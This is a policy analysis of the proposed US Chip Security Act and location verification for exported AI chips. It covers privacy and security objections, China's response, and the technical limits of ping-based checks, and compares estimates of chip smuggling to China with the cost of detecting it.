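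Hoefer's last objection, which he calls "regulatory theater", is that honest companies would spend time and money on the system and report false alarms, while smugglers would find a way round it. Any check that applies to everyone has this problem to some degree. How serious it would be here depends on how many smugglers can beat the check and how many honest owners fail it. The amendment's provision for different rules in different regions would reduce the burden on low-risk buyers. In Malaysia and Singapore, though, honest buyers already carry a burden without any location check, because many of them have needed a licence since November.

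Some people who had no objection to the technology doubted that the US would keep wanting to restrict China's access to chips. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only if the government wants such restrictions, and that this desire "may not exist for much longer". President Trump's decision that December to allow H200 sales to China seemed to support his view. A year later, however, congressional leaders had agreed to pair the Chip Security Act with a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China.

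### Security, privacy and government records

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries most about hackers. American agencies, hospitals and allied governments use the same chips that exporters ship abroad. If the location software had a flaw, a hostile state might use it to find or disrupt chips inside sensitive systems. Older chips might keep the flaw long after engineers had removed it from new ones.

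The security concern is serious, because a program that answers messages from outside gives attackers one more thing to probe, and the owner has to open a firewall for it. An attacker would gain little from software that can only sign a random number, but much more from software with wide control over the machine. The Action Fund replies that the check would build on attestation features already in the chips. The Decoder, summarising Reuters' report of December 2025, says software experts agreed that a location check need not compromise a chip's security. However, that depends on careful design, which a law cannot guarantee.

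The June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives offers some protection because it would not apply to chips inside the United States. American military and hospital systems would therefore not need the software, although allied ones might. The July 2025 House draft said that the bill did not direct Commerce to require anything that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, but by June 2026 the wording was "meaningfully undermine", which leaves Commerce room to accept some added risk.

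Supporters have the stronger argument about the privacy of the location check itself. A ping gives a rough location and nothing about the customer's work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that data-centre operators already record the power use of each GPU, which can reveal when a company is training a model. The group also says that the bill does not permit government surveillance, since companies keep the location data unless they find a problem. This is less convincing, because Commerce could still keep its own register of chips and users, though "surveillance" may be too strong a word for that. In the 2025 text, only holders of licences or other authorisations had to supply information for the register. Under the June amendment, Commerce could demand that information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security.

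Shao also notes that the 2025 text required Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality" when introducing later, secondary mechanisms, but not for the first location check. The June amendment has much the same gap, although it requires Commerce to consult privacy experts.

Shortly before the committee's vote, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another trade association, warned in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that the bill might lead to "workload verification". Companies would then have to report to Washington on what their customers' chips were computing, which few foreign companies would welcome. The 2025 text did order a study of workload verification, but Huizenga's August 2025 draft in the U.S. House of Representatives had already dropped the phrase, and it does not appear among the studies in the June 2026 amendment. Commerce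 could still study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use, which could include workload verification.

Many countries have laws about where companies may store data and who may see it. TechNet argues that their governments might regard a remote check on chips inside their borders as American access to their infrastructure, even if no customer data left the building. They could respond by insisting on hardware under local control. This objection would remain even if the software were harmless and the records well protected. The June amendment tells Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries with such data laws and to be flexible where necessary. That could resolve a legal conflict, but it would do less to reassure a government that did not trust the United States.

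### China summons Nvidia

China's government was the first to act on that kind of distrust. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had reversed an effective ban on selling the chip weeks earlier.

The Chinese regulator gave two reasons for summoning Nvidia, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It said that American lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features on exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the backdoor risks in the H20 and submit supporting material, citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data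 security and personal information.

The notice did not name the Chip Security Act, but Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took the remark about lawmakers as a reference to it. China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2025), made the connection openly by following its account of the summons with a description of the bill, which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May.

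Nvidia denied the charge the same day, telling the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (*China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*, 2025). Within days, it published a longer post against backdoors and kill switches.

The regulator was right about the lawmakers, but its claim about remote shutdown is more doubtful. Bill Foster's plan for a start-up lock had introduced the idea in Washington, but he had described tracking, not shutdown, as readily available. The regulator did not identify its experts or describe a flaw in the H20.

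Chinese commentators soon suggested that the regulator could open similar investigations into other American chips, according to Asia Times. Over several weeks, officials had also sent Chinese companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Bloomberg Government's China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025). They discouraged its use most strongly for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

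Opponents of the bill can point out that the proposal alone gave a foreign regulator grounds to question an American product, before Congress had passed anything or Nvidia had released a location feature. CSIS expects Beijing to present even a limited tracking requirement as American overreach and to use it to encourage other countries to look for different suppliers.

The lesson has limits, because China had other reasons to discourage purchases of the H20. It was investing heavily in its own chipmakers and wanted them to have customers. CSIS itself notes that Beijing had used earlier American export controls, which involved no tracking, to justify investment in the Chinese chipmakers Biren and Moore Threads. Without the Chip Security Act, the regulator might well have found another complaint. The bill is also meant to keep smuggled chips out of China, so China's reaction is a poor guide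 to how customers in Germany or Malaysia would behave.

### Reporting, restricting and disabling

Much of the argument about backdoors treats three functions as one. A chip could help *report* its location by answering a ping. It could *restrict* its own use through geofencing, which would make it slow down or stop outside an approved area. Or someone could *disable* it remotely with a kill switch.

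| | Report a location | Restrict use by location | Disable a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip smuggled to Shenzhen | Keeps working, but its replies are too slow to clear it | Slows down or stops | Works until somebody turns it off |
| Main risk to an honest owner | A false alarm | An outage when the location check fails | An outage caused by an attacker or a foreign government |
| Original bill, May 2025 | Required | Not required, but possible after a study | Not required, but possible after a study |
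| Proposed amendment, June 2026 | Ping-based checks are one of four options | Commerce has no instruction to require it | Commerce has no instruction to require it |

The 2025 text did not require a kill switch, but it called for Commerce to study ways to modify smuggled chips, which gave critics some reason to fear one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy went too far in writing that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch, because Commerce could have studied the idea and rejected it. But the group could point to serious proposals for restricting chips. In January 2024, for example, the research organisation RAND proposed licences that would let a chip do a set amount of processing before the owner had to renew them.

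Huizenga's drafters removed that study in July 2025 and added the clause on kill switches and geofencing, about two weeks before China summoned Nvidia. Supporters have since overstated what the clause does. The Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and FDD Action says the clause "ensures" that mechanisms won't affect how a chip functions. Even CSIS, a critic, describes the draft as prohibiting such features.

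Under the clause, nothing in the measure "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require kill switches. Commerce could not claim that this law had ordered it to demand one, but the law would not stop it from doing so under some other power. The June amendment also states that it does not direct the Secretary to limit Commerce's other enforcement powers, including those under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The courts would have to decide whether that act supports a demand for a kill switch, and the administration has shown no sign of wanting one. If the sponsors want to forbid kill switches, they could write that Commerce "may not require" them.

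A ban would also address the critics' most reasonable fear, that a location check might be a first step toward a geofence. A geofence needs a trustworthy signal of where the chip is, and a location check would supply one. A later firmware update could then stop the chip from running unless it had recently passed the check. Nvidia would have to write and sign that update, and customers would have to install it, so nobody could add it through the check itself. But a foreign buyer planning to keep a data centre for many years may reasonably care what the US government could require in later years.

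### Would foreign buyers go elsewhere?

The trade associations argue that all this would lead to lost sales. In a letter to congressional leaders on behalf of 80 companies, ITI (2025) said there were "strong indications" that the bill would make American chipmakers less competitive. It said Chinese rivals could advertise their chips as "tracking-free", and allies would have to choose between better American chips and Chinese ones they might see as safer. The letter cites no lost orders, buyer surveys or statements from foreign governments as evidence. ITI wanted Congress to back the AI Action Plan's work on location verification and a proposed $122 million increase in BIS's budget.

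Flynn makes a more careful version of the argument in his article for Dataquest. He accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations themselves. He calls allies' worries about American technology "unfounded" but says they could still reduce sales. He argues that a legal requirement would look like American government control, whatever the software did, and that some countries are already replacing American software or banning their agencies from using certain products. This is plausible because buyers act on what they believe. But trade associations that describe a location check as government tracking also help spread the belief they warn about.

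CSIS offers the F-35 fighter jet as a parallel. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or walked back purchases, partly because of worries about American control through the aircraft's software. Rising costs and a wish for independence also played a part, so it is unclear how much the software mattered. The comparison also fits a kill switch better than a location check, because air forces fear that Washington could ground their jets in a crisis, whereas a chip that fails the check keeps working.

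Buyers would also need another supplier to switch to. CSIS suggests that chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could gain from seeming politically neutral, though not necessarily from better technology. Supporters and opponents mention Huawei most often as a rival, but in 2025 Transformer described Huawei's chips as far behind American ones in quality and scale. The Action Fund adds that China cannot yet make enough chips to meet world demand. A company that needs the fastest chips this year is unlikely to give them up over a location check. The risk of losing buyers would grow if Chinese chips improved, and it is probably greatest with governments, which may accept slower chips for more control.

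Supporters of the bill predict the opposite effect on sales. Senator Tom Cotton and his fellow sponsors wrote in a March 2026 letter, published by his office, that new methods against diversion would "open new markets". In the June letter reported by NBC News, the six tracking companies, which stand to gain from a mandate, promised "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and more.

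These promises rest on the reasoning that officials who know where chips are need not restrict whole regions. That is sound up to a point, but when BIS imposed its licence requirement on Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries in November 2026, it did not offer to exempt buyers who accept location checks.

The Congressional Budget Office also expects the Chip Security Act to increase the number of licences that BIS denies, though it does not estimate by how much. It expects very few additional people or companies to face penalties. Denying a licence to a smuggler is no loss, but the bill's sponsors promise larger, faster exports, and the only official forecast of its effect on licences points the other way.

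Evidence from people who buy or sell chips abroad is scarce. The most direct comes from Richard Rudometkin, the server company executive with customers in Malaysia. He told Martin that it was too early to know whether the new export rules would reduce business or only delay it, but he had no such reservations about adopting Nvidia's location software. However, he is only one seller and works for an American company, so his Malaysian customers might see it differently. He was also talking about free software from Nvidia rather than a legal requirement.

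Two other facts suggest that some buyers will accept monitoring in return for chips. Customers were enrolling GPUs in Nvidia's service before it became compulsory for anyone, and G42 and Humain accepted security and reporting requirements to get their chips. Neither fact is conclusive. Nvidia's customers may have wanted the maintenance alerts, and Nvidia has not said how many of them are outside the United States. The two Gulf companies badly wanted the very large purchases they were negotiating.

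The Southeast Asian governments with the most at stake have played almost no part in the American debate. ITI and TechNet both predict how foreign governments will react, but neither quotes an official from Malaysia or Singapore. Singapore has charged three men with fraud in a case that reportedly involves chips smuggled to DeepSeek, as Transformer noted. The charges suggest that Singapore's authorities want to stop the trade, but they don't show that the authorities would welcome an American check on data centres in their territory.

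Better evidence may come from Nvidia's decision to require neoclouds outside the United States to use its software. If buyers dislike location checks as much as ITI fears, some of these companies will probably delay their orders or switch suppliers. If the checks make approval easier, as the bill's sponsors expect, BIS will probably begin to grant licences faster to companies that use them.

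## Can a chip's country be established reliably?

The two sides have disagreed since the spring of 2025 about whether location checks work. That May, Bill Foster called the technology readily available, and independent technical experts told Reuters that they agreed. Two sources added that Google already tracked its own AI chips. Semiconductor Engineering places ping-based checks among several "relatively mature methods already in use". But the Semiconductor Industry Association calls the bill's requirements untested, and Hoefer argues that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale", partly because chips sit inside servers in buildings that outsiders can't easily see into.

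The two sides mean different things by "feasible". Engineers can certainly time a signed reply from a chip, but a regulator needs an answer it can trust even when the chip's owner would profit from a false one. Google's tracking of its own chips does little to show that this is possible, because Google has no reason to deceive itself. Hoefer's point about hidden chips is a weak objection to a ping, because nobody has to see the chip for it to reply. His objection about doing this "at scale" is harder to dismiss, because nobody appears to have published results from a large trial.

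CSET's September 2026 study is probably the fullest assessment by researchers with no commercial interest. CSET concluded that location verification would help enforcement and that the government could introduce it at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But its researchers also found significant shortcomings, which they think have received too little attention.

### How CSET compared the methods

CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In the ordinary sense of those words:

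- A verifiable method gives an outsider evidence to check, so that nobody has to take the owner's word.
- An accurate method places the chip closely enough to answer the question, which here is usually what country it is in.
- A secure method still gives the right answer when the owner tries to falsify it.
- A repeatable method lets officials check the same chip again next month, since a chip that was in Malaysia on Monday can be in China by Friday.

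Feldgoise told Tavenner that the study covered physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, ping-based checks and "topology" methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Every method except physical inspections and ping-based checks fell short on security, and some also did on verifiability or accuracy.

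*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), first published by IAPS, rates several of the same methods for effectiveness. It mostly agrees with CSET's paper but differs on mail-in inspections.

| Method | Did it meet all four of CSET's criteria? | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes | High |
| Ping-based verification | Yes | High |
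| Mail-in inspection | No | High |
| Video inspection | No | Medium |
| Inventory management tools | No | Not rated |
| GPS | No | Not rated |
| Network topology | No | Not rated |

An inventory tool depends on what the owner's machines report. Going by Nvidia's documentation, Fleet Intelligence is closer to this kind of tool than to a ping-based check, because nothing there ties the location it reports to a reply time. A video inspection has a similar weakness, since the owner's staff hold the camera. Avellar and Grunewald worry that AI could now generate convincing live video of a data centre. They suggest giving the staff unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack, and using cameras that digitally sign their footage.

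In a mail-in inspection, officials pick chips by serial number and the owner must send them in. Avellar and Grunewald would allow 24 to 48 hours for delivery to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, so that a chip in another country would probably arrive late. They think this would cause owners little disruption. At one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 controlled GPUs, staff already replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year because of faults.

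They also warn that an owner might send a replica, or a different chip with the right label. This may be why CSET rated the method lower on security, and the disagreement could depend on how the embassy checks the chip. A false label could fool a clerk who only reads the serial number, but it would no longer work if the embassy could power up the chip and have it sign a fresh random number.

An advantage of physical inspection and pings is that the owner doesn't supply the evidence of location. An inspector visits the building, and a ping relies on the speed of light. Evidence from GPS, a video or an inventory list passes through equipment that the owner controls.

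A method that meets all four criteria can still be fooled. Prosecutors allege that the men connected with Super Micro whom they charged in March 2026 staged an inspection with non-working dummy servers. The dummies allegedly carried manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers matching equipment that was already in China or on its way there. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm.

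Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the machines run and examine the labels for tampering. For stronger proof, they suggest having a powered-on chip confirm its identity by attestation. That would combine the two methods CSET favours, since the inspector would establish the location and the chip's key would identify the chip.

### What decides accuracy

CSET puts the accuracy of ping-based verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Tech Times account of its study relayed by Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Over fibre, a signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 32 km and back. Brass and Aarne gave a somewhat more optimistic best case of 10 km in 2024.

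An error of 20 miles (32 km) does not matter when checking whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, which are more than 1,000 km apart. But it is too large to tell a data centre in Singapore from one in Johor Bahru, about 25 km away in Malaysia. If an export licence names a particular building, a ping cannot show that the chip is still inside it.

Most checks won't narrow a chip's location to within 20 miles because replies are delayed on the way. Repeating the exchange removes much of the temporary delay, but it doesn't help if the route is always indirect, as when every message from a data centre in Seoul goes through another country before reaching a landmark across town. In that case, the operator has to find a landmark with a better connection or build one.

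A landmark also has to be closer to the chip than to the country it is meant to rule out. Singapore is about 2,200 km from Hanoi but about 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a landmark in Singapore cannot show that a chip in Hanoi is outside China, however good the connection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend putting landmarks in or near the main data-centre hubs, with dense networks of them near countries with a high risk of diversion.

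More landmarks cannot remove every difficulty, though. Suppose a chip is *D* km from the nearest point in China. From any landmark, that point is at most *D* km farther away than the chip is. The delays must therefore add less than *D* km to the circle around at least one landmark, or the circles will all include that point. Over fibre, each millisecond of lost time adds 100 km, so if a reply loses *w* milliseconds, the check can exclude China only when

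100 × *w* < *D*.

Given a suitable landmark, a chip 1,000 km from China can still pass with almost 10 ms of extra delay, but one 100 km away can pass only if the extra delay is less than 1 ms. Building more landmarks may reduce the extra delay, but it can't raise these limits.

### A data centre in Hanoi

Vietnam shows how much the result can vary within one country. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, while Ho Chi Minh City is roughly 870 km from Hainan. If each city has a landmark and an honest data centre joined by 30 km of cable, the signal spends 0.3 ms travelling there and back. The rest of the round-trip time is spent in routers, in the server and in the chip while it signs.

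| Round trip to the landmark in the same city | Maximum distance over fibre | Maximum distance in a vacuum | Can the check exclude China from Hanoi? | Can it exclude China from Ho Chi Minh City? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 ms | 60 km | 90 km | Yes | Yes |
| 1.2 ms | 120 km | 180 km | Only if no link is faster than fibre | Yes |
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | No | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No | No |

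A reply after 3 ms would be enough to show that a chip was in Vietnam if it was supposed to be in Ho Chi Minh City, but not if it was supposed to be in Hanoi. If somebody moved the Hanoi chips just across the border, the landmark might still record 3 ms, so officials could not tell a smuggler from an honest owner with a slightly slow server.

The operator could improve the odds by measuring how quickly a genuine chip can sign and subtracting that time from every reading. This would be safe as long as nobody could make the chip sign faster or extract its key. If a chip needs at least 2 ms to sign, a 3 ms reading in Hanoi leaves 1 ms for travel and other delays, which gives a limit of 100 km over fibre. That would clear the chip. If the calculation assumes vacuum speed instead, the limit is 150 km, which would not clear it.

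For data centres this close to China, it would be more sensible to rely on inspections and use pings as a supplement. Location is easier to verify in Malaysia and Singapore, the places that matter most in the current smuggling cases. Both are far enough from China to allow for several milliseconds of delay, as long as the landmarks are nearby.

### What decides security

Voltgrid News also relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Because delay can only make a chip look farther away, an adversary would have to compromise the chip's key or the landmark, or exploit a wrong assumption about how fast signals can travel.

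The assumed signal speed is the easiest to protect, because no private connection can carry data faster than light travels in a vacuum. Using that speed as the limit causes more chips that are where they should be to fail the check, but placing landmarks near the data centres makes it more practical, since a short route adds less delay.

Landmarks need protection too, since anyone who took control of one could falsify its measurements. An operator could reduce this risk by comparing measurements from landmarks run by different companies.

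Tee and Happel fear that an adversary could extract a chip's key. The key's security is the hardest part to judge from outside, and a smuggler has unlimited physical access to the chip. O'Gara and colleagues also said that protection against physical tampering needed more research, especially where the attacker might be a government. Neither paper shows that extraction would be easy or cheap on the newest chips. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 2,400 chips might have to extract 2,400 keys, unless a design flaw exposed them all.

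Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a hardware fingerprint, which identifies a chip by measurable differences between it and others of the same model. In small tests, their method recognised GPUs it had seen before with up to 100 per cent accuracy. That is promising, but telling a few chips apart is much easier than telling hundreds of thousands apart. If the method misidentified one chip in a thousand, checking 100,000 GPUs once would produce about 100 errors.

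The reliability of the check also depends on which component signs the reply. Avellar and Grunewald suggest storing the key in a "trusted platform module (TPM) or similar solution". In many servers, a TPM is a separate part on the main circuit board. If that part held the key and signed the replies, they would show the landmark where the circuit board was, but not where the GPUs were. Avellar and Grunewald seem to intend a secure module inside the AI chip itself, and a regulator would need to require that.

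Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, the chipmaker would update the firmware, add software to handle the messages and keep the signing function largely separate from the rest of the chip. None of this requires a redesigned chip, and they include it among measures that could be ready in about a year. But updates cannot fix every weakness in the circuitry that protects the key, so the system could still be vulnerable to an expert with the hardware in a laboratory.

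Older chips add uncertainty because Fleet Intelligence monitors them without attestation. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia hasn't said which generations its new requirement for neoclouds will cover. If the requirement is broad, a neocloud full of H200s could comply by installing the software, even though its chips wouldn't sign anything.

### What people have tried so far

Several groups have tested parts of a location check. None of these tests comes close to a full trial against people trying to cheat.

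| What they tried | Who did it | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing signals between servers at known places | Brass and Aarne, for IAPS | Delay ruled out China for Tokyo from a landmark in Osaka, but only at the speed of light in fibre |
| A basic ping-based check on Nvidia H100 chips | Avellar and Grunewald do not name the builder | It worked, but they call it "rudimentary" and give no error rate |
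| Tracking AI chips in its own data centres | Google, according to two Reuters sources | Google uses it, but is checking on itself |
| Software that estimates a chip's country | Nvidia, in private demonstrations in 2025 | Unnamed sources described it, and Nvidia published no results |
| Recognising GPUs by hardware fingerprint | Tee and Happel | Up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests of identity, not location |

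The H100 prototype is the most useful evidence that existing chips can take part in a timed exchange, which weakens the objection that a location check needs new hardware. It provides little evidence about how often honest data centre operators would fail the check or how much effort cheating would take.

Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location verification based on communication delays. That overstates what Nvidia has said on the record, because only an unnamed official described the delay method.

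### Foster's account of what Nvidia said in private

Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November 2026, that Nvidia representatives had said to him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". This is the strongest claim about Nvidia's abilities, and it went further than anything the company had said publicly. But nothing was in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

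The magazine had asked Nvidia in October whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling. Nvidia did not answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). It replied that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion", which it called "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had.

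Foster has designed chips, so he is less likely than most politicians to misunderstand a technical answer, but it is unclear what "this" covered. By November the bill allowed inspections, company statements or pings, and Nvidia could certainly manage the first two. Foster said the remark came up in a discussion of technical safeguards, which suggests something more ambitious, but he did not say that Nvidia had promised any level of accuracy or resistance to cheating. He also did not ask why Nvidia had not adopted such safeguards voluntarily.

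It is unclear which method Nvidia's engineers had in mind. Newsroom America's summary of the article describes a ping as a GPU signalling its location when it comes online, but in a timed check the chip only signs a number. A system in which the chip reported its own location would be much easier to build than a timed check and much less reliable.

Foster told the magazine that he planned a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip could not connect unless the licence was valid. If the licence also depended on location, a wrong reading could stop a compliant data centre from operating, whereas under the present bill it would normally lead to an inquiry. The location check would then need to be much more reliable than one used only to decide what to investigate.

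### A test that could settle the matter

CSET recommends that BIS first let companies choose their own form of location verification, then decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. The testing period would show how often honest owners have trouble with verification, but it would be a poor way to find out how often cheating succeeds, because a smuggled chip that passes looks the same as a legally held one. Testers can count the smuggled chips that pass only if they already know where every chip is.

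A convincing public test would therefore place chips at known sites and hide the locations from whoever runs the check. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which CSIS wants to study feasibility, could organise it. The testers could declare France off limits for the exercise, so that no chips would need to go to China. They could put some chips in France and the others in Germany and Belgium, including a few close to the French border. They would then publish, for each chip generation, the share of permitted chips that failed and the share of forbidden chips that passed.

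The test would have to be fairly large. If chips at 300 sites all passed, the testers could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of similar sites would fail. The sites would need separate internet connections, because a thousand chips in one building share the same route and provide little more evidence than one chip. Even a 1 per cent failure rate, if it applied to individual chips, would mean that about 1,000 of the 100,000 or more GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers would fail the check.

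In a second part of the test, security specialists should get the hardware, a budget and several months to make the forbidden chips pass. The organisers could publish how many succeeded and what it cost per chip while keeping the methods secret. An attack that took an expert team months for every chip would worry regulators much less than one that worked on a whole data centre at once.

Nvidia could make the test more useful by submitting Fleet Intelligence and explaining how it determines a chip's country. If the final defence bill keeps the June amendment's 210-day study, the Commerce Department could run at least the first part of the test before sending Congress its recommendations.

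## Would location checks catch smuggling at a reasonable cost?

Even a reliable location check would be poor value if smugglers moved only a few chips or if nobody acted on the results. Researchers have tried to estimate the scale of smuggling and the cost of detecting it. Their estimates of the scale are very uncertain, but even if the low ones are right, a fairly cheap system would probably not have to catch much smuggling to be worthwhile.

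### How many chips reach China

In October 2023, before the large cases came to light, CNAS (2023) estimated that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. It hoped enforcement could limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, too few to supply even one AI lab. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist published a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, far above both ranges.

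They produced it with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks random values for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of results. Their model had two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and ship them to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chipmakers, and re-export some of them. The authors took order sizes and the number of front companies from reported cases where they could, and guessed otherwise.

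As a rough check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers have reason to exaggerate.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, uses two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The first counts the chips that investigators or journalists say have left legitimate supply chains, then lowers the count for false or exaggerated allegations and raises it for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the average number of chips each handles in a year. For example, 75 sellers averaging 1,600 chips would account for 120,000. This method then adds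 an allowance for buyers who bypass the market and arrange their own smuggling.

| Median estimate (90 per cent range) | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Chips in both years | Both years, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | Uses the figure above | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 |
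| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI's total is higher in these units because it thinks roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The introduction to Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise puts the two-year total at over 450,000 chips, in line with Epoch AI's median.

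These estimates are less independent than they look in the table. ChinaTalk's analyst started from Grunewald and Fist's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its grey-market model from them. All three also depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

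Suppose that chips equivalent to 150,000 H100s have reached China in known cases. If investigators detect 80 per cent of smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. If they detect 25 per cent, it is 600,000, and if they detect 10 per cent, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's range from this part of its model is slightly wider, at 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### What the known cases establish

Feldgoise told Tavenner that indictments and investigative journalism had revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, but that this was a minimum and the undetected share might be 50 or 90 per cent of the total. C4ADS says its own count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low, because it covered only six months of government records and only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

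Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, which it treats as neither a minimum nor a maximum. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But Epoch AI thinks the true total is almost certainly higher, because undetected cases probably outweigh exaggerated ones.

Two cases account for more than four-fifths of the chips on that list. The larger is the alleged Super Micro scheme, with about 80,000 chips in servers worth $2.5 billion. Prosecutors say the servers went to a front company and most then went on to China, but the only amount they specify as having arrived is $510 million worth, for April and May 2025.

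The other is Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company at the centre of the November scandal. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of about 50,000 is grounds for an investigation but does not prove that any chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Jensen Huang did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire wrote that the most important purpose of that week's hearings was to find out how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies.

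Uncertainty about the scale of smuggling is an argument for location checks. Grunewald and Fist point out that checks would produce data on this as well as leads. At present, a government that wants to know whether its export controls work has to extrapolate from the smugglers it has caught.

For policy, whether the smuggled total is large enough to help Chinese developers matters more than whether it is 300,000 or 600,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and at the top of its range they made up most of that capacity. The alleged cases alone would equal about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself.

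### Pings against inspections

CSET compared the cost of the two methods that had met all four of its criteria, ping-based verification and physical inspection. Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections. CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections.

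Inspections cost more than pings mainly because inspectors have to keep travelling to every site, while a landmark server can ping thousands of chips remotely. As companies install more chips in more places, the cost of inspections rises much faster than the cost of pings, so CSET expects the advantage of pings to grow.

Avellar and Grunewald, writing for IAPS, estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million, on top of the $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The hardware in the Super Micro case was worth about $31,000 per chip at the manufacturer's price. At that price, the most expensive server network would cost as much each year as about 400 chips, or about one in 700 of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2025. The servers would not have to expose many smuggled chips to justify their cost, although a chip's price does not measure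 the harm it does in the wrong hands, and exposing a smuggled chip does not recover it.

Those two sums leave out what chip owners would spend on compliance and what officials would spend on following up alarms. Following up alarms could easily cost more than both sums together, because investigators are expensive and a check with a high error rate would give them many false alarms to investigate.

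Whether pings are better value than inspections depends partly on how many sites hold exported chips, as a simple calculation separate from CSET's model shows. Suppose an inspection costs $25,000 and reveals every missing chip at the site. The government could carry out 500 inspections a year for the price of the most expensive landmark network. If exported chips were spread evenly over 5,000 sites, inspectors would find a tenth of the missing ones, and pings would be better value if they exposed more than that. With 1,000 sites, pings would have to expose more than half. With 500, inspectors could visit every site, and pings could at best expose as many missing chips as they did.

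This calculation assumes one visit a year, which favours inspections. Annual visits aren't enough, since an owner can ship the chips the next morning, and monthly visits would cost twelve times as much. But the calculation also assumes that inspectors choose sites at random, which understates what they would find. Real inspectors would start with suspicious sites, and if Epoch AI's list is representative, a few large companies account for most of the missing chips. Well-chosen visits to two of them might have revealed more than hundreds of visits elsewhere.

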